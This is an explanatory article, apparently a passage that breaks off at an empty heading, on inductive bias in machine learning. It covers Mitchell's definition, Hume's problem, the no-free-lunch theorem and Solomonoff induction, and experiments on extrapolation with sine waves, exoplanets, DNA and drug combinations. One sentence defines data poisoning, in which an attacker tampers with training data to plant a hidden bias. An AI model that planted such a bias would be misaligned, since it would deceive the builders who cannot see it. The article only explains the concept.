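# Inductive bias: the assumptions by which machine learning generalises beyond its data, and the risks of leaving them unstated

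## Why training data cannot settle what lies beyond them

Inductive bias is whatever makes a machine-learning system prefer one generalisation over another when both fit its training data equally well. Machine learning builds models from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer collects messages that people have already marked as spam or ordinary mail, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers agree with the marks. The model is only useful for messages nobody has marked, but no collection of marked messages logically implies the right answer for an unmarked one, so the system must also rely on some assumption beyond the data. Calling this assumption a "bias" does not imply prejudice or error, and it may well be true.

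The examples come from some population of inputs, called the training distribution, which might be all the mail that one company received last year. A new message from that population is in-distribution, and a message from a different population, such as the mail of a company in another country, is out-of-distribution. A learner (the whole training procedure) can output only certain functions from inputs to answers, and these make up its hypothesis class. One such class is all straight lines. Another is everything a particular neural network can compute. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, and training changes the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Predicting inside the region that the training data cover is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. A change of distribution does not always require extrapolation, since the new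 population may contain the same kinds of message in different proportions.

Extrapolation matters most where people hope to find something new. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, uses "generalisation" only for reaching new physical regimes, as distinct from interpolation. Astronomers have billions of unlabelled observations but few confirmed examples, and if they train a model on simulations, the real sky may differ systematically from them, which Ting calls domain shift. Methods that agree on the training data can disagree outside their range. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, works like a lookup of the nearest training examples and cannot go beyond their range. A polynomial of high degree can pass through every training point and swing wildly where there are none.

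### Mitchell's argument and its ancestor

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. He argued that a learner with no such basis can do no better than memorise. Gordon and desJardins quote his wording and then broaden it in a survey of how learning systems select their biases.

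If a learner's hypothesis class contains every possible yes/no rule, and it has no preference among the rules that fit its examples, it can give answers only for inputs in its training set. For each fitting rule that answers yes on a new input, another rule answers no on that input and agrees with the first on every other, so it fits the examples too. The fitting rules therefore split evenly on every input outside the training set, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing either answer.

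Bias can also be stated as a list of premises. In lecture notes on concept learning, Riddle (1999) defines the inductive bias of a learner as any minimal set of assertions which, added to the training examples, makes the learner's answers follow by deduction. Her example is Candidate-Elimination, an early algorithm that keeps every hypothesis in its class that fits the examples. Its one premise is that the class contains the right concept. If the premise is false, more examples will not help, because a learner cannot learn a concept that its fixed language cannot describe. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) made this point in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* and proposed ways for a program to extend its own language.

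The difficulty goes back to David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. The fact that the sun has risen every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reconstructs Hume's argument in two parts. We cannot justify induction by deduction, because a past pattern can break off without contradiction. We also cannot justify it by experience, because appealing to its past success already relies on induction. Hume thought every inductive inference rests on a single principle, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober later objected that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Sober's version suits machine learning better, because it focuses on the premise behind a particular prediction, which one can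 at least write down and argue about.

### Eight bowls of oats

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the problem with breakfast. A bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not, and the task is to predict from these three inputs whether it will taste good. Three yes/no inputs give eight possible bowls. Suppose someone has tasted six of them, with these results:

| Hot | Bright | Smelly | Tasty |
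|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | ? |
| yes | yes | yes | ? |

Four completions fit the six labels: both remaining bowls are tasty, neither is, only the odourless one is, or only the smelly one is. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both bowls right under one completion, one right under two completions and neither right under the last. Every learner therefore averages 50% across the four completions, including one that guesses by flipping a coin.

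Most readers will still have an opinion about the last two bowls, because the table seems to follow the rule that oats are tasty when they don't smell. We can see what that opinion assumes by restricting the hypothesis class to rules of the form "the label equals one input or its negation". There are six of these: tasty when hot, cold, bright, dull, smelly or odourless. The first row of the table eliminates hot, bright and smelly, and the second eliminates cold and dull. The remaining rule agrees with the other four rows, and it labels the seventh bowl tasty and the eighth not tasty. Any six labelled bowls would leave at most one rule, because any two of the six rules disagree on at least four of the eight bowls, and therefore on at least two of the labelled ones.

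The labels are the same as before. Only the class has shrunk, and the class was an assumption about how taste works. Only six of the 64 ways to label six bowls match a rule in the class, so if taste depended on some combination of inputs, the learner would usually find that no rule fits. But the assumption can also fail undetected. If an eater dislikes smelly oats except when the bowl is both hot and bright, the six labels come out exactly as in the table, the single-input rule fits all of them, and the learner is wrong about the eighth bowl. Re-testing on the first six will not reveal the error. This is an example of underspecification, in which many models pass training and testing but behave differently in use.

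The counting works at any size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers a function with n possible inputs and k possible labels, where a learner has observed the labels of m inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and at any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them assign each label. For the oats, n is 8, k is 2 and m is 6, so four functions fit, and at each unobserved input two of them assign one label and two assign the other.

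### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a result of the same kind for learning in general, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem; Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law" for generalisation. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible inputs with yes/no labels. A learning situation is a probability distribution that generates inputs together with their labels, so the same input may sometimes get one label and sometimes the other. The learner receives a sample and returns a classifier, which is scored only on its errors on inputs outside the sample. Every learner's expected error, averaged over all possible learning situations with equal weight, is exactly one half.

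Wolpert summarised the theorem by saying that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". This applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and picking whichever method does best on it. Under the theorem's averaging, cross-validation has no advantage over picking the method that does worst.

The proof assumes finitely many inputs, a score that counts each error as one and each correct answer as zero (the result can fail under other scores), no credit for inputs already in the sample, and a learner that works from data alone. The result depends mostly on the equal weighting, which critics attacked straight away. Rao and colleagues observed in 1995 that it describes a universe in which learning is impossible, because the next label is still fifty-fifty however many examples the learner has seen. It is therefore unsurprising that all learners do equally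 badly there. Wolpert answered that the user of an algorithm has to show that the real distribution over situations favours it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the critics were wrong to accept this burden. In their view, Wolpert must justify the equal weights, as well as the assumption that some objective random process determines which learning situations arise. Their argument seems the stronger one. But a weaker result holds without any averaging. For every learner that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. In the textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, a learner that has seen at most half of the possible inputs faces some task on which its expected error, over all inputs, is above a quarter, while another learner makes no errors. This is enough for practical purposes, since it means that no learner of this type is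 universal and that each one's successes in some situations come with failures in others that were learnable.

### Does one general assumption go far enough?

A common lesson drawn from the theorem is that every problem needs its own tailored method. Another, more sceptical lesson is that no learning algorithm has any formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the sceptical lesson, arguing that the theorem concerns learners whose only input is data, while most standard methods also take a model. The model is a hypothesis class or, in Bayesian methods, a prior distribution, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. These methods have no bias about the problem until a user supplies the model.

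Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a class F the function with the fewest errors on the training sample. Suppose F is finite and the n examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is. Then the expected error of the chosen function on a new draw exceeds that of the best function in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With 10,000 examples and a class of a million functions, the bound is about 2.6 percentage points. Squaring the size of the class, to a million million, raises the bound only to about 3.7 points. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most training errors, converges just as reliably on the worst function in F. So, relative to a given class, empirical risk minimisation is in a clear sense the better method.

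Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. It does not justify the choice of F, and any defence of that choice will rely on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, so the problem of induction returns. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the training examples, a condition they say can be relaxed to a form of stationarity "but not much beyond". They also concede that separating method from model is much more contentious in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. This matters because a user who never supplies an explicit model has no obvious point at which to state the assumption.

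An example by Ebtekar and colleagues shows how much the bound leaves open. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner sees that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations and gives 9. The cubic belongs to a large class, with 19⁴ = 130,321 members, whose size might explain the fit. But it also belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which has 361 members, exactly as many as the class of straight lines ax + b. Both of these classes are small enough to protect against overfitting, the error of matching the training sample much better than fresh data, so neither their size nor the bound favours one over the other. A small class that lacks a good approximation to the truth will underfit,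 or do poorly even on the training sample, and the theory does not determine which small class to choose.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that the structure of real-world data supplies an answer. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs the data. Almost all random data are incompressible by this measure, since at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits. An average over all possible datasets is therefore mostly an average over noise, whereas real datasets tend to be compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular datasets and two standard collections of small photographs, and included the size of the network in the compressed length. For most of the tables and both photograph collections,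 the total was far shorter than a direct listing of the labels, which makes it almost impossible that the labels were random. They also measured a matching bias towards simplicity in neural networks, including some that were untrained. If problems share this structure and learners share this bias, one learner can work for a great many problems.

They therefore advise builders to keep the hypothesis class large and discourage complicated answers with a soft penalty instead of excluding them. In one test they fitted a high-degree polynomial and penalised each term more heavily the higher its degree. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and as an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful. They also calculated that if a practitioner chose among 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples, there was a 99% probability that the chosen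 model's error on fresh data would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points from its held-out error. On this view, tailoring models by hand is much less necessary than the usual reading of the theorem suggests.

Goldblum and colleagues accept the mathematics and prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, which shows that no classifier of limited size can beat guessing on a large enough set of random labels. Their argument is about failure on a whole learning problem, which they distinguish from failure on out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs. They do not claim that current networks have the right preference everywhere. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, perform a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms. On problems with recursive structure, they can also learn shortcuts that generalise poorly.

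Ebtekar and colleagues share the enthusiasm for simplicity but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Any particular string has a short description in a suitably chosen language, so a bare appeal to simplicity can justify any preference. They argue that past success cannot justify a preference either, because the counting argument also applies one level up. If each past problem is treated as a single observation and the next problem as the unobserved input, all possible next problems remain equally well supported. A learner that starts without a preference never acquires one, even through evolution. Suppose each creature in a vast population is born to compute one function on the numbers 0 to 18 and dies when it gives a wrong answer. If every function is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

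Ebtekar and colleagues build their proposal on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff put forward in 1964. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible programs, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. They measure length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the observer already has access to, so a program that fetches a software library or a dataset with one short command counts as short. They then prove a bound on regret, the amount by which a predictor's total loss exceeds a rival's. On any sequence of data, the mixture's regret against a rival is at most the information about that sequence that the rival's code contains and the observer lacks, up to a constant. No short program can generate such information, so a rival can do much better than the mixture only if its code contained some of it from the start.

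This is the most careful form so far of the claim that one general preference is enough. The claim's proponents say they cannot be sure that Solomonoff induction will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because that would require knowing which programs ever produce further output, which no algorithm can decide in general. The proponents call the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it preliminary.

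For someone who has to use a model, the three papers disagree less than they seem to. All three accept that a learner with nothing but data has to start from a bias. The bound of Sterkenburg and Grünwald and the held-out calculation of Goldblum and colleagues both assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The regret bound doesn't need that assumption, but it guarantees nothing about any single prediction. A general preference for simplicity is a sensible default, and the success of general-purpose models suggests that it works for a wide range of problems, but it would still get the eighth bowl of oats wrong. Background knowledge could have helped there, since someone who had met the eater would have known about the exception. Such knowledge is what people know about a problem independently of the training examples, such as a physical law, a symmetry or a cause.

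Interpolation and extrapolation both need assumptions, but those behind interpolation are much easier to check. A builder can hold back some examples from the training distribution and test the model on them, and a model whose assumptions fail inside the region the data cover will tend to do badly. This test cannot check assumptions about what lies beyond that region, because the builder has no examples from there.

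### Where assumptions enter a system

A modern system seldom has one place where its builders declare a model. Assumptions enter at several stages:

- Choice of data. Whoever decides which cases to collect also decides where the model will interpolate and where it will have to extrapolate. Even casting a real problem as a formal task, with certain inputs and certain labels, is a modelling step that can introduce bias, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note.
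- Feature map, the transformation that turns raw inputs into what the model receives. An analyst who computes the ratio of two measurements and throws the measurements away has assumed that only the ratio matters.
- Architecture. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of an image, which amounts to assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A fully connected network assumes almost nothing about how its inputs relate, and for that reason, as Ting explains, needs far more data.
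- Loss, the formula that scores errors during training. When the same input can have several outcomes, squared error pulls the model towards their average and absolute error towards their median.
- Training method, including penalties, the order of the examples and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Goldblum and colleagues argue that architecture matters more than this algorithm, since networks can generalise well even when it makes no use of gradients, the slopes that normally guide each adjustment.
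- Pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before fine-tuning, that is, further training on a smaller and more specific one. A foundation model is a model that has had such broad pretraining and that people then adapt to many tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues count the weights of a pretrained model as part of the vantage point, so whatever the first round of training left in them works as an assumption about the second.

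At each stage the assumption may be a deliberate bias, which someone chose for a stated reason, or a default bias, which came with standard tools or data and which nobody chose for the problem at hand. A convolutional network is a deliberate bias if an astronomer picks it because a galaxy is the same galaxy wherever it sits in the frame, but a default if she copies it from a tutorial. Explicit models can contain default biases too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that most users of Bayesian methods select their prior partly for convenience, and that for logistic regression, a common statistical classifier, a standard choice is a bell curve centred on zero for every coefficient. Taken literally, this prior expresses a belief that each input probably matters little, which few of its users would say they hold.

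Researchers have not settled whether builders should put in more assumptions by hand. Ting recommends encoding symmetries and conservation laws in the architecture, because this lets a model learn from few labelled examples. Ebtekar and colleagues point to computer vision, where convolutional networks overtook hand-designed features and have since been largely displaced by architectures with even weaker built-in structure. Both can be right, since labels are scarce in astronomy, while ordinary photographs are plentiful. But weakening the architecture's built-in structure does not reduce the total amount of assumption in a system, because the data leave the answer just as undetermined as before. More of the assumptions then have to come from the data collection, the training method and the pretraining, which fewer people examine. An outsider can also introduce a bias through data poisoning,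 which means tampering with the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker chooses this bias deliberately, but the builders do not know it is there.

Four questions help to find the assumption in a particular system. The first is what the data left open, meaning which two or more models fit equally well but disagree somewhere that matters. The second is what decided between those models, which will be one or more of the items in the list above. The third is whether anyone chose it and wrote it down. An unrecorded assumption can be true, but the next person to use the model cannot know when it stops being true. The fourth is what happened when the model was given inputs that its training data did not cover.

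## A sine wave and a polynomial that fit the same data

The bowls of oats allow only eight inputs, so a reader can write down every rule that fits. When the input is a number that varies continuously, infinitely many functions fit any finite sample, and two of them can be almost identical where the data lie and wildly different elsewhere. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, studied what decides between such functions. Their main example pairs the sine wave, sin x, with the polynomial

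x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

The polynomial is the sine's Taylor polynomial of degree 9, which is constructed to match the sine as closely as possible near zero. The training window runs from −π to π, one full wave. Inside it the two functions typically differ by 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's typical size. Outside it, the sine is 0 at both x = 2π and x = 3π, while the polynomial is about 12 at the first point and close to 800 at the second. Both functions are smooth and have short formulas, so a general preference for smoothness or simplicity gives little reason to pick one over the other.

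### One network, two sets of inputs

Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network with five hidden layers on 128 noiseless points of the sine wave and tested it between π and 3π. They measured the average absolute error as a percentage of the average absolute true value. With x itself as the input, the network's error was 0.3% inside the training window and 155.9% outside it, which is worse than the 100% a model would score by always answering zero. When an identical network received sin x and cos x instead of x, its error was 0.3% both inside and outside the window.

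The pair (sin x, cos x) gives the position of a point on a circle of radius 1, at angle x. As x goes from −π to π, the point travels once round the circle, and from π to 3π it travels round again. The test inputs all lie outside the training range on the number line, but on the circle each one lands where training inputs have already been. The feature map therefore turns extrapolation into interpolation by restricting the hypothesis class. A network that receives only the point on the circle must give the same output at x and x + 2π, so it cannot represent the polynomial or any other function that does not repeat every 2π.

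This helps a great deal, because one of the two inputs is the answer itself. A linear combination of the inputs can also produce waves of any height and starting point, but the experimenters chose the wavelength instead of fitting it to the data.

The sine and cosine features are not correct in themselves either. Aguilar and colleagues also scored every model as if the polynomial were the truth, and repeated the training with data from the polynomial. They included SINDy, which fits a short formula using terms from a fixed list, here powers of the input up to the ninth.

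| Learner and input | Data from | Error outside if the sine is true | Error outside if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, sin x and cos x | sine | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Network, x | sine | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| SINDy, x | sine | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| Network, x | polynomial | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| SINDy, x | polynomial | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

SINDy with x as its input extends the data as a polynomial whether they came from the sine wave or the polynomial, and it is exactly right when they came from the polynomial. The network with x as its input is wrong in both cases because its curve levels off outside the window. Neither function does this, and nobody specified that the network should.

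### What data inside the window can decide

Aguilar and colleagues call two processes observationally equivalent to within ε on a window if the root-mean-square difference between them, taken over the training distribution, is at most ε. Suppose one of two such processes generated n examples, and each label carries random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone who knows both candidates has to say which one produced the data, by any procedure at all. According to their Proposition 1, for at least one of the two processes the chance of a correct answer is at most

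Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 10 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.1, and Φ(0.1) is about 54%. That is barely better than tossing a coin. For the bound to allow a success rate of 90%, the same problem would need about 16,400 examples.

To prove the bound, it is enough to bound the average of the two success rates, because the worse one cannot exceed it. For any fixed set of inputs, the two processes imply two lists of n true values. The noise affects both lists equally, so the best test's average success rate depends only on the distance between them relative to σ. The root-mean-square of that distance is at most √n · ε. The success rate rises ever more slowly as the squared distance grows, so variation in the inputs cannot push the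 average above the bound.

The bound applies to cross-validation, training error and every other score that uses only data from the window, since all of them count as procedures here. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible learning situations, but this proposition needs only two functions, and both can be arbitrarily smooth. A smaller hypothesis class helps only if it leaves out one of the two, and data from the window cannot reliably show which one to leave out. Data from beyond the window can help, because the two processes differ more there.

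However, the proposition does not explain the sine experiment. As σ shrinks towards zero, the bound rises to 100% and rules nothing out, and with no noise, data inside the window fully distinguish the sine from the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their experiment shows that ordinary training fails to use information that the data contain. Training leaves a small error, and several very different functions fit to within that error, so the feature map and the kind of model determine which one is learned. Aguilar and colleagues observed this for the methods they tried and did not prove it for all methods.

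Another test used a function of several angles, with both clean and noisy data. With little noise, the network with the right features had about one-fortieth of the error outside the window that the network without them had. With heavy noise, its error was still about 30% smaller, but every network did worse than a constant prediction.

### Planets and genes

In these experiments the researchers knew the true function because they had written it. To test on real measurements, they used data on planets around other stars from the NASA Exoplanet Archive and predicted each planet's orbital period T from its distance a to its star and the star's mass M. The training set had 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun. The test set had 481 planets further out, at up to 20 times the Earth's distance.

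By Kepler's third law, T² is proportional to a³/M. Taking logarithms gives a linear equation, log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant, so the law provides a feature map that replaces each variable with its logarithm.

| Learner | Inputs | Error, close planets | Error, distant planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | a, M | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Network | log a, log M | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Linear regression | log a, log M | 4.2% | 3.8% |
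| SINDy | log a, log M | 3.9% | 2.1% |

From the close planets alone, linear regression estimated the two exponents as 1.493 and −0.493. The scores of the three learners with logarithms differ by half a percentage point on close planets, and nobody could have guessed from them that one learner would miss by 60.9% on more distant planets. The test is weaker as evidence about nature, because astronomers usually use this same law to calculate a planet's distance from its period and its star's mass. The catalogue therefore probably follows the law more closely than independent measurements would. The comparison of learners is still fair, since all of them used the same catalogue.

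In the other test with real data, the task was to tell whether a 300-letter fragment of DNA came from a stretch that encodes a protein. Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers on 10,000 fragments from baker's yeast and tested them, with no further training, on five other organisms. The share of the letters G and C in their DNA ranges from 19% in a malaria parasite to 65% in the tuberculosis bacterium, compared with 38% in yeast.

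Two of the models had only standard ways of encoding each letter's position. Two others also received features based on the genetic code, which is nearly the same in all living things. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, so coding stretches have a pattern with a period of three letters. The model with more of these features also used the number of three-letter groups that end a protein, which are rare inside a gene read in the right phase, and the mix of amino acids that a fragment would produce. Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a random coding fragment above a random non-coding one, so guessing scores 0.5.

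| Organism | Learned positions | Sinusoidal positions | Rhythm of three | All genetic-code features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast (held-out chromosome) | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.903 | 0.962 |
| Malaria parasite | 0.606 | 0.483 | 0.905 | 0.960 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.718 | 0.750 |

The model with the full set of features also performed best on the three remaining organisms. This result is harder to interpret than the one for planets, because the genetic-code features already helped a lot on yeast, so part of their advantage elsewhere may come from making a better classifier everywhere. Comparing how far each model's performance fell from its level on yeast partly corrects for this. On the malaria parasite, the model with learned positions fell by 0.139 and the model with all the genetic features by 0.002, so the features almost eliminated the drop. On the tuberculosis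 bacterium, the drops were 0.286 and 0.212, a much smaller improvement. The study's remaining test on real data, which used tissue images from several hospitals, is covered in the section on medical models.

### Pretrained models and the form of their inputs

Even with a pretrained model, a user can change the assumptions behind its predictions by formatting the data differently. Aguilar and colleagues tested two foundation models with fixed weights: TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. TabPFN's error outside the window was 226.2% when it received the sine data as a column of x values, but 0.1% when it received the same data as columns of sin x and cos x.

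TimesFM did fairly well from the sequence of values alone, with an error of 8.9%, and adding sine and cosine columns reduced the error to 1.0%. However, when the values came from the polynomial, its forecast was within 9.5% of the sine wave and 99.8% away from the polynomial. TimesFM continued the curve as a wave because of an assumption from pretraining, which a user who had only wave-like data would never notice.

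Changing the format works only if the model can use the new coordinates. For a second pair of functions, x² and 4^(x−1), it may not be able to. They agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms turns x² into a straight line but, unlike the circle, leaves the test inputs outside the training range. Training inputs between 1 and 2 become 0 to 0.69, and test inputs between 2 and 10 become 0.69 to 2.30, so a model must still extend the line. TabPFN keeps its predictions within the range of its training labels, so logarithms did not help it. Its error on x² was 80.3% without them and 85.4% with them.

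Sequence models raise a related problem because they need some encoding of each item's position. Aguilar and colleagues built a task in which the correct label depends only on position and the labels repeat after a fixed number of steps. They trained three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and S4D) on sequences of four periods and tested them on the next two. With the two most common encodings, every architecture had an error of almost 0% on positions seen in training and above 96% on later ones, where guessing gives 99.6%. When they instead encoded each position as a point on a circle, with exactly one full turn per period, each architecture's average error on later positions was at most about 0.2%.

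They also tried encodings whose period the network could adjust during training. The correct solution was now in the hypothesis class, but training often failed to find it. For transformers with four adjustable frequencies, the error was 0% on familiar positions and averaged between 33% and 67% on later ones, depending on the period. A learner therefore needs a bias towards the right function as well as the ability to represent it. The architecture can sometimes supply this bias. In a side test, an S4D model with a small internal state and no position encoding made no errors, while larger versions mostly failed.

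### Choosing features with data from just outside the window

Someone who doesn't know the right features could list some candidates and use data to choose among them. The usual method is cross-validation, which scores the candidates only on held-back training data. Aguilar and colleagues compared this with near-boundary validation, which scores them on a strip of data just outside the training window. They trained on 200 slightly noisy points of a sine wave between −π and 0, and the strip had 100 points between 0 and π. The candidate feature sets, each used in a linear regression, were sine and cosine, powers of x up to the seventh, powers of x up to the ninth, and x alone.

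Over 300 trials, near-boundary validation chose sine and cosine every time. Cross-validation chose them 244 times (81.3%), chose one of the two polynomials in the other 56 trials, and never chose x alone. This is consistent with the explanation that cross-validation can easily reject a candidate that fits the window badly, but the polynomials fit it nearly as well as the sine does, so noise can decide between them. On the strip, the polynomials start to become less accurate. A second proposition applies the same formula as the first to a strip of m points. If the two processes have a root-mean-square difference of D at those points, the best possible test is right with probability exactly Φ(√m · D / 2σ). Since D is larger outside the window, fewer points are needed there to distinguish the processes equally reliably.

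The method needs labelled data from outside the region that the training data cover, which is often just what people lack. It also needs the right features to be on the list. And the strip has to be wide enough. The 100% figure comes from a strip as wide as the whole training window. With the same noise in the labels and strips of different widths, the results were:

| Width of strip, as share of training window | Correct choices with 25 points | Correct choices with 100 points |
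|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| 2.5% | 68.7% | 78.0% |
| 5.1% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| 20.4% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Strips much thinner than about 5% of the window therefore did worse than cross-validation, which needs no data from outside the window. However wide the strip is, two candidates can also agree on both the window and the strip and separate only beyond them. Even so, a builder who can take a few measurements beyond the usual range will probably learn more from them than from the same number inside it.

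### When the right features fail, and when half-right ones do harm

Good features help only if the model can use them. In the exoplanet test, the network given logarithms still erred by 60.9%, because nothing in its training favoured a straight line outside the training range. For x², also with logarithms, linear regression erred by 3.2% and the network by 83.3%. In a simulated chemical reaction whose rate depends on the product of two concentrations, linear regression on the right products made no measurable error outside the training range, while a network with the same inputs erred by 16.9%.

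Linear models do not always extrapolate better, because the feature map and the model class have to suit each other as well as the problem. For the function sin x · cos 2x, Aguilar and colleagues gave both models the sines and cosines of x and 2x as features. Linear regression erred by about 82%, because no weighted sum of those four features gives the product. The network erred by 2.5%, because it can multiply them.

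The data must also cover the new coordinates densely enough, which can take a great many examples when there are many inputs. In a test with four angles whose sines multiply together, the researchers supplied exactly the right features and varied only the number of examples. With 81 examples, or three per angle (3⁴), the network did worse than a constant answer. With 256 it explained about 66% of the variation, and with 625 about 99%. The researchers estimate the threshold at roughly four examples per angle, which means 4^d examples for d angles, or 65,536 for eight. Scores inside and outside the training range were almost identical throughout, because the feature map had turned extrapolation into interpolation.

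A partly wrong assumption can be better or worse than none, depending on how it is wrong. In a test with two angles, the researchers set the frequency in the feature map 10% too low. Outside the window, the typical error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact map and 0.554 for no map, so the nearly right assumption was much better than none. Inside the window, however, the wrong map had an error of 0.004, lower than the exact map's 0.008, so anyone who chose features by their fit to the training distribution would have chosen the wrong map.

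They then took four angles that interact and applied the exact map to only some of them, leaving the others as plain numbers:

| Angles with the right features | Typical error outside the window |
|---|---|
| none | 0.353 |
| one | 0.503 |
| two | 0.599 |
| three | 0.535 |
| all four | 0.009 |

Getting three of the four assumptions right gave a larger error than getting none right, and getting the fourth right removed nearly all the error. A constant answer would have scored 0.246, so the network with no map was a weak baseline. Partly correct inputs also increased the error in the exoplanet data. Linear regression's predictions for the distant planets were off by 63.1% with plain distance and mass, 3.8% with the logarithms of both, and more than 9,999% with plain distance and the logarithm of mass.

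Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2024), in *Informed Machine Learning*, describe the trade-off in building knowledge into a learner as a sum of errors. The knowledge shrinks the learner's hypothesis class. This reduces the estimation error, which comes from having only a finite sample, but adds a new term, the gap between the best function in the original class and the best function that remains. If the knowledge is true, the gap is about zero and the total error falls. If it is false, the gap adds an error that more data cannot reduce. In one example, they fitted polynomials to a damped oscillation and penalised departures from the oscillator's equation. This extrapolated far better than a penalty that only encouraged smoothness.

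This sum measures error on the training distribution, so it understates the risk outside that distribution. When the frequency was 10% too low, the error caused by the false assumption did not appear in the training range.

### Predicting drug combinations from single drugs

Other researchers start from an assumption about the whole process and prove what follows from it. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) consider experiments that vary one factor at a time. For example, a laboratory may have tested several dozen cancer drugs individually, each at several doses, and want to predict the effects of pairs. The single-drug tests cover each drug's dose range but none of the combinations.

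DExtrI assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate effects, one per drug, plus one or more interaction terms. Each interaction term has the form g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise), where x₁ and x₂ are doses, β₁ and β₂ are weights and g is some curve. The noise goes inside g, whereas most statistical models add it at the end. If natural variation between samples works like a slightly higher or lower dose, some single-drug results show how g behaves at values that the doses alone never reach. The method therefore learns the whole spread of outcomes at each dose, not just the average. It also assumes that the interaction part always rises with the noise, so the size of the noise can be inferred from a result's percentile.

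Šola and colleagues prove that, under these and some further conditions on the curves, single-drug data determine the distribution of outcomes for every combination within the tested dose ranges. The same data are not enough if noise is added at the end, so whether the question can be answered depends on where we assume randomness enters.

The results are good but mixed. Šola and colleagues trained the models on 11,856 single-drug measurements from one collection of cancer drugs and tested them on 358,560 measurements of pairs. DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.045, against 1.675 for a model with no interactions and 2.519 for an ordinary network. These errors are in units of the variance of the single-drug results, so even the lowest was large. On a second, much bigger collection, the model with no interactions did best, with an error of 0.731 against 0.820 for DExtrI. DExtrI also had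 the lowest error on seven of eight tasks that involved predicting how well a network would perform under different training settings, from only 39 measurements each. On the eighth, it did clearly worse than an earlier method, which Šola and colleagues put down to the settings having little effect in that task.

Because the conditions are written down, a pharmacologist can dispute them before anyone relies on a prediction. But the neural network that implements DExtrI does not enforce all of them, and Šola and colleagues leave open how well the method works when the conditions hold only approximately. They usually allow a single interaction term and report that the results rarely depend much on this choice. They add that this is hard to confirm from the single-factor data alone, so a laboratory wanting to check would have to test some combinations.

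## What ordinary neural networks assume when nobody chooses

In the sine experiment, the network that received plain x levelled off outside its training window because of its activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Aguilar and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Far enough from the training data, every first-layer unit is on a flat part of its curve, so the network's output stops changing.

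Another common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. Far from its training data, a ReLU network continues in a straight line rather than levelling off. A user who picks ReLU because a software library offers it has assumed this behaviour without deciding to.

### Straight lines beyond the data

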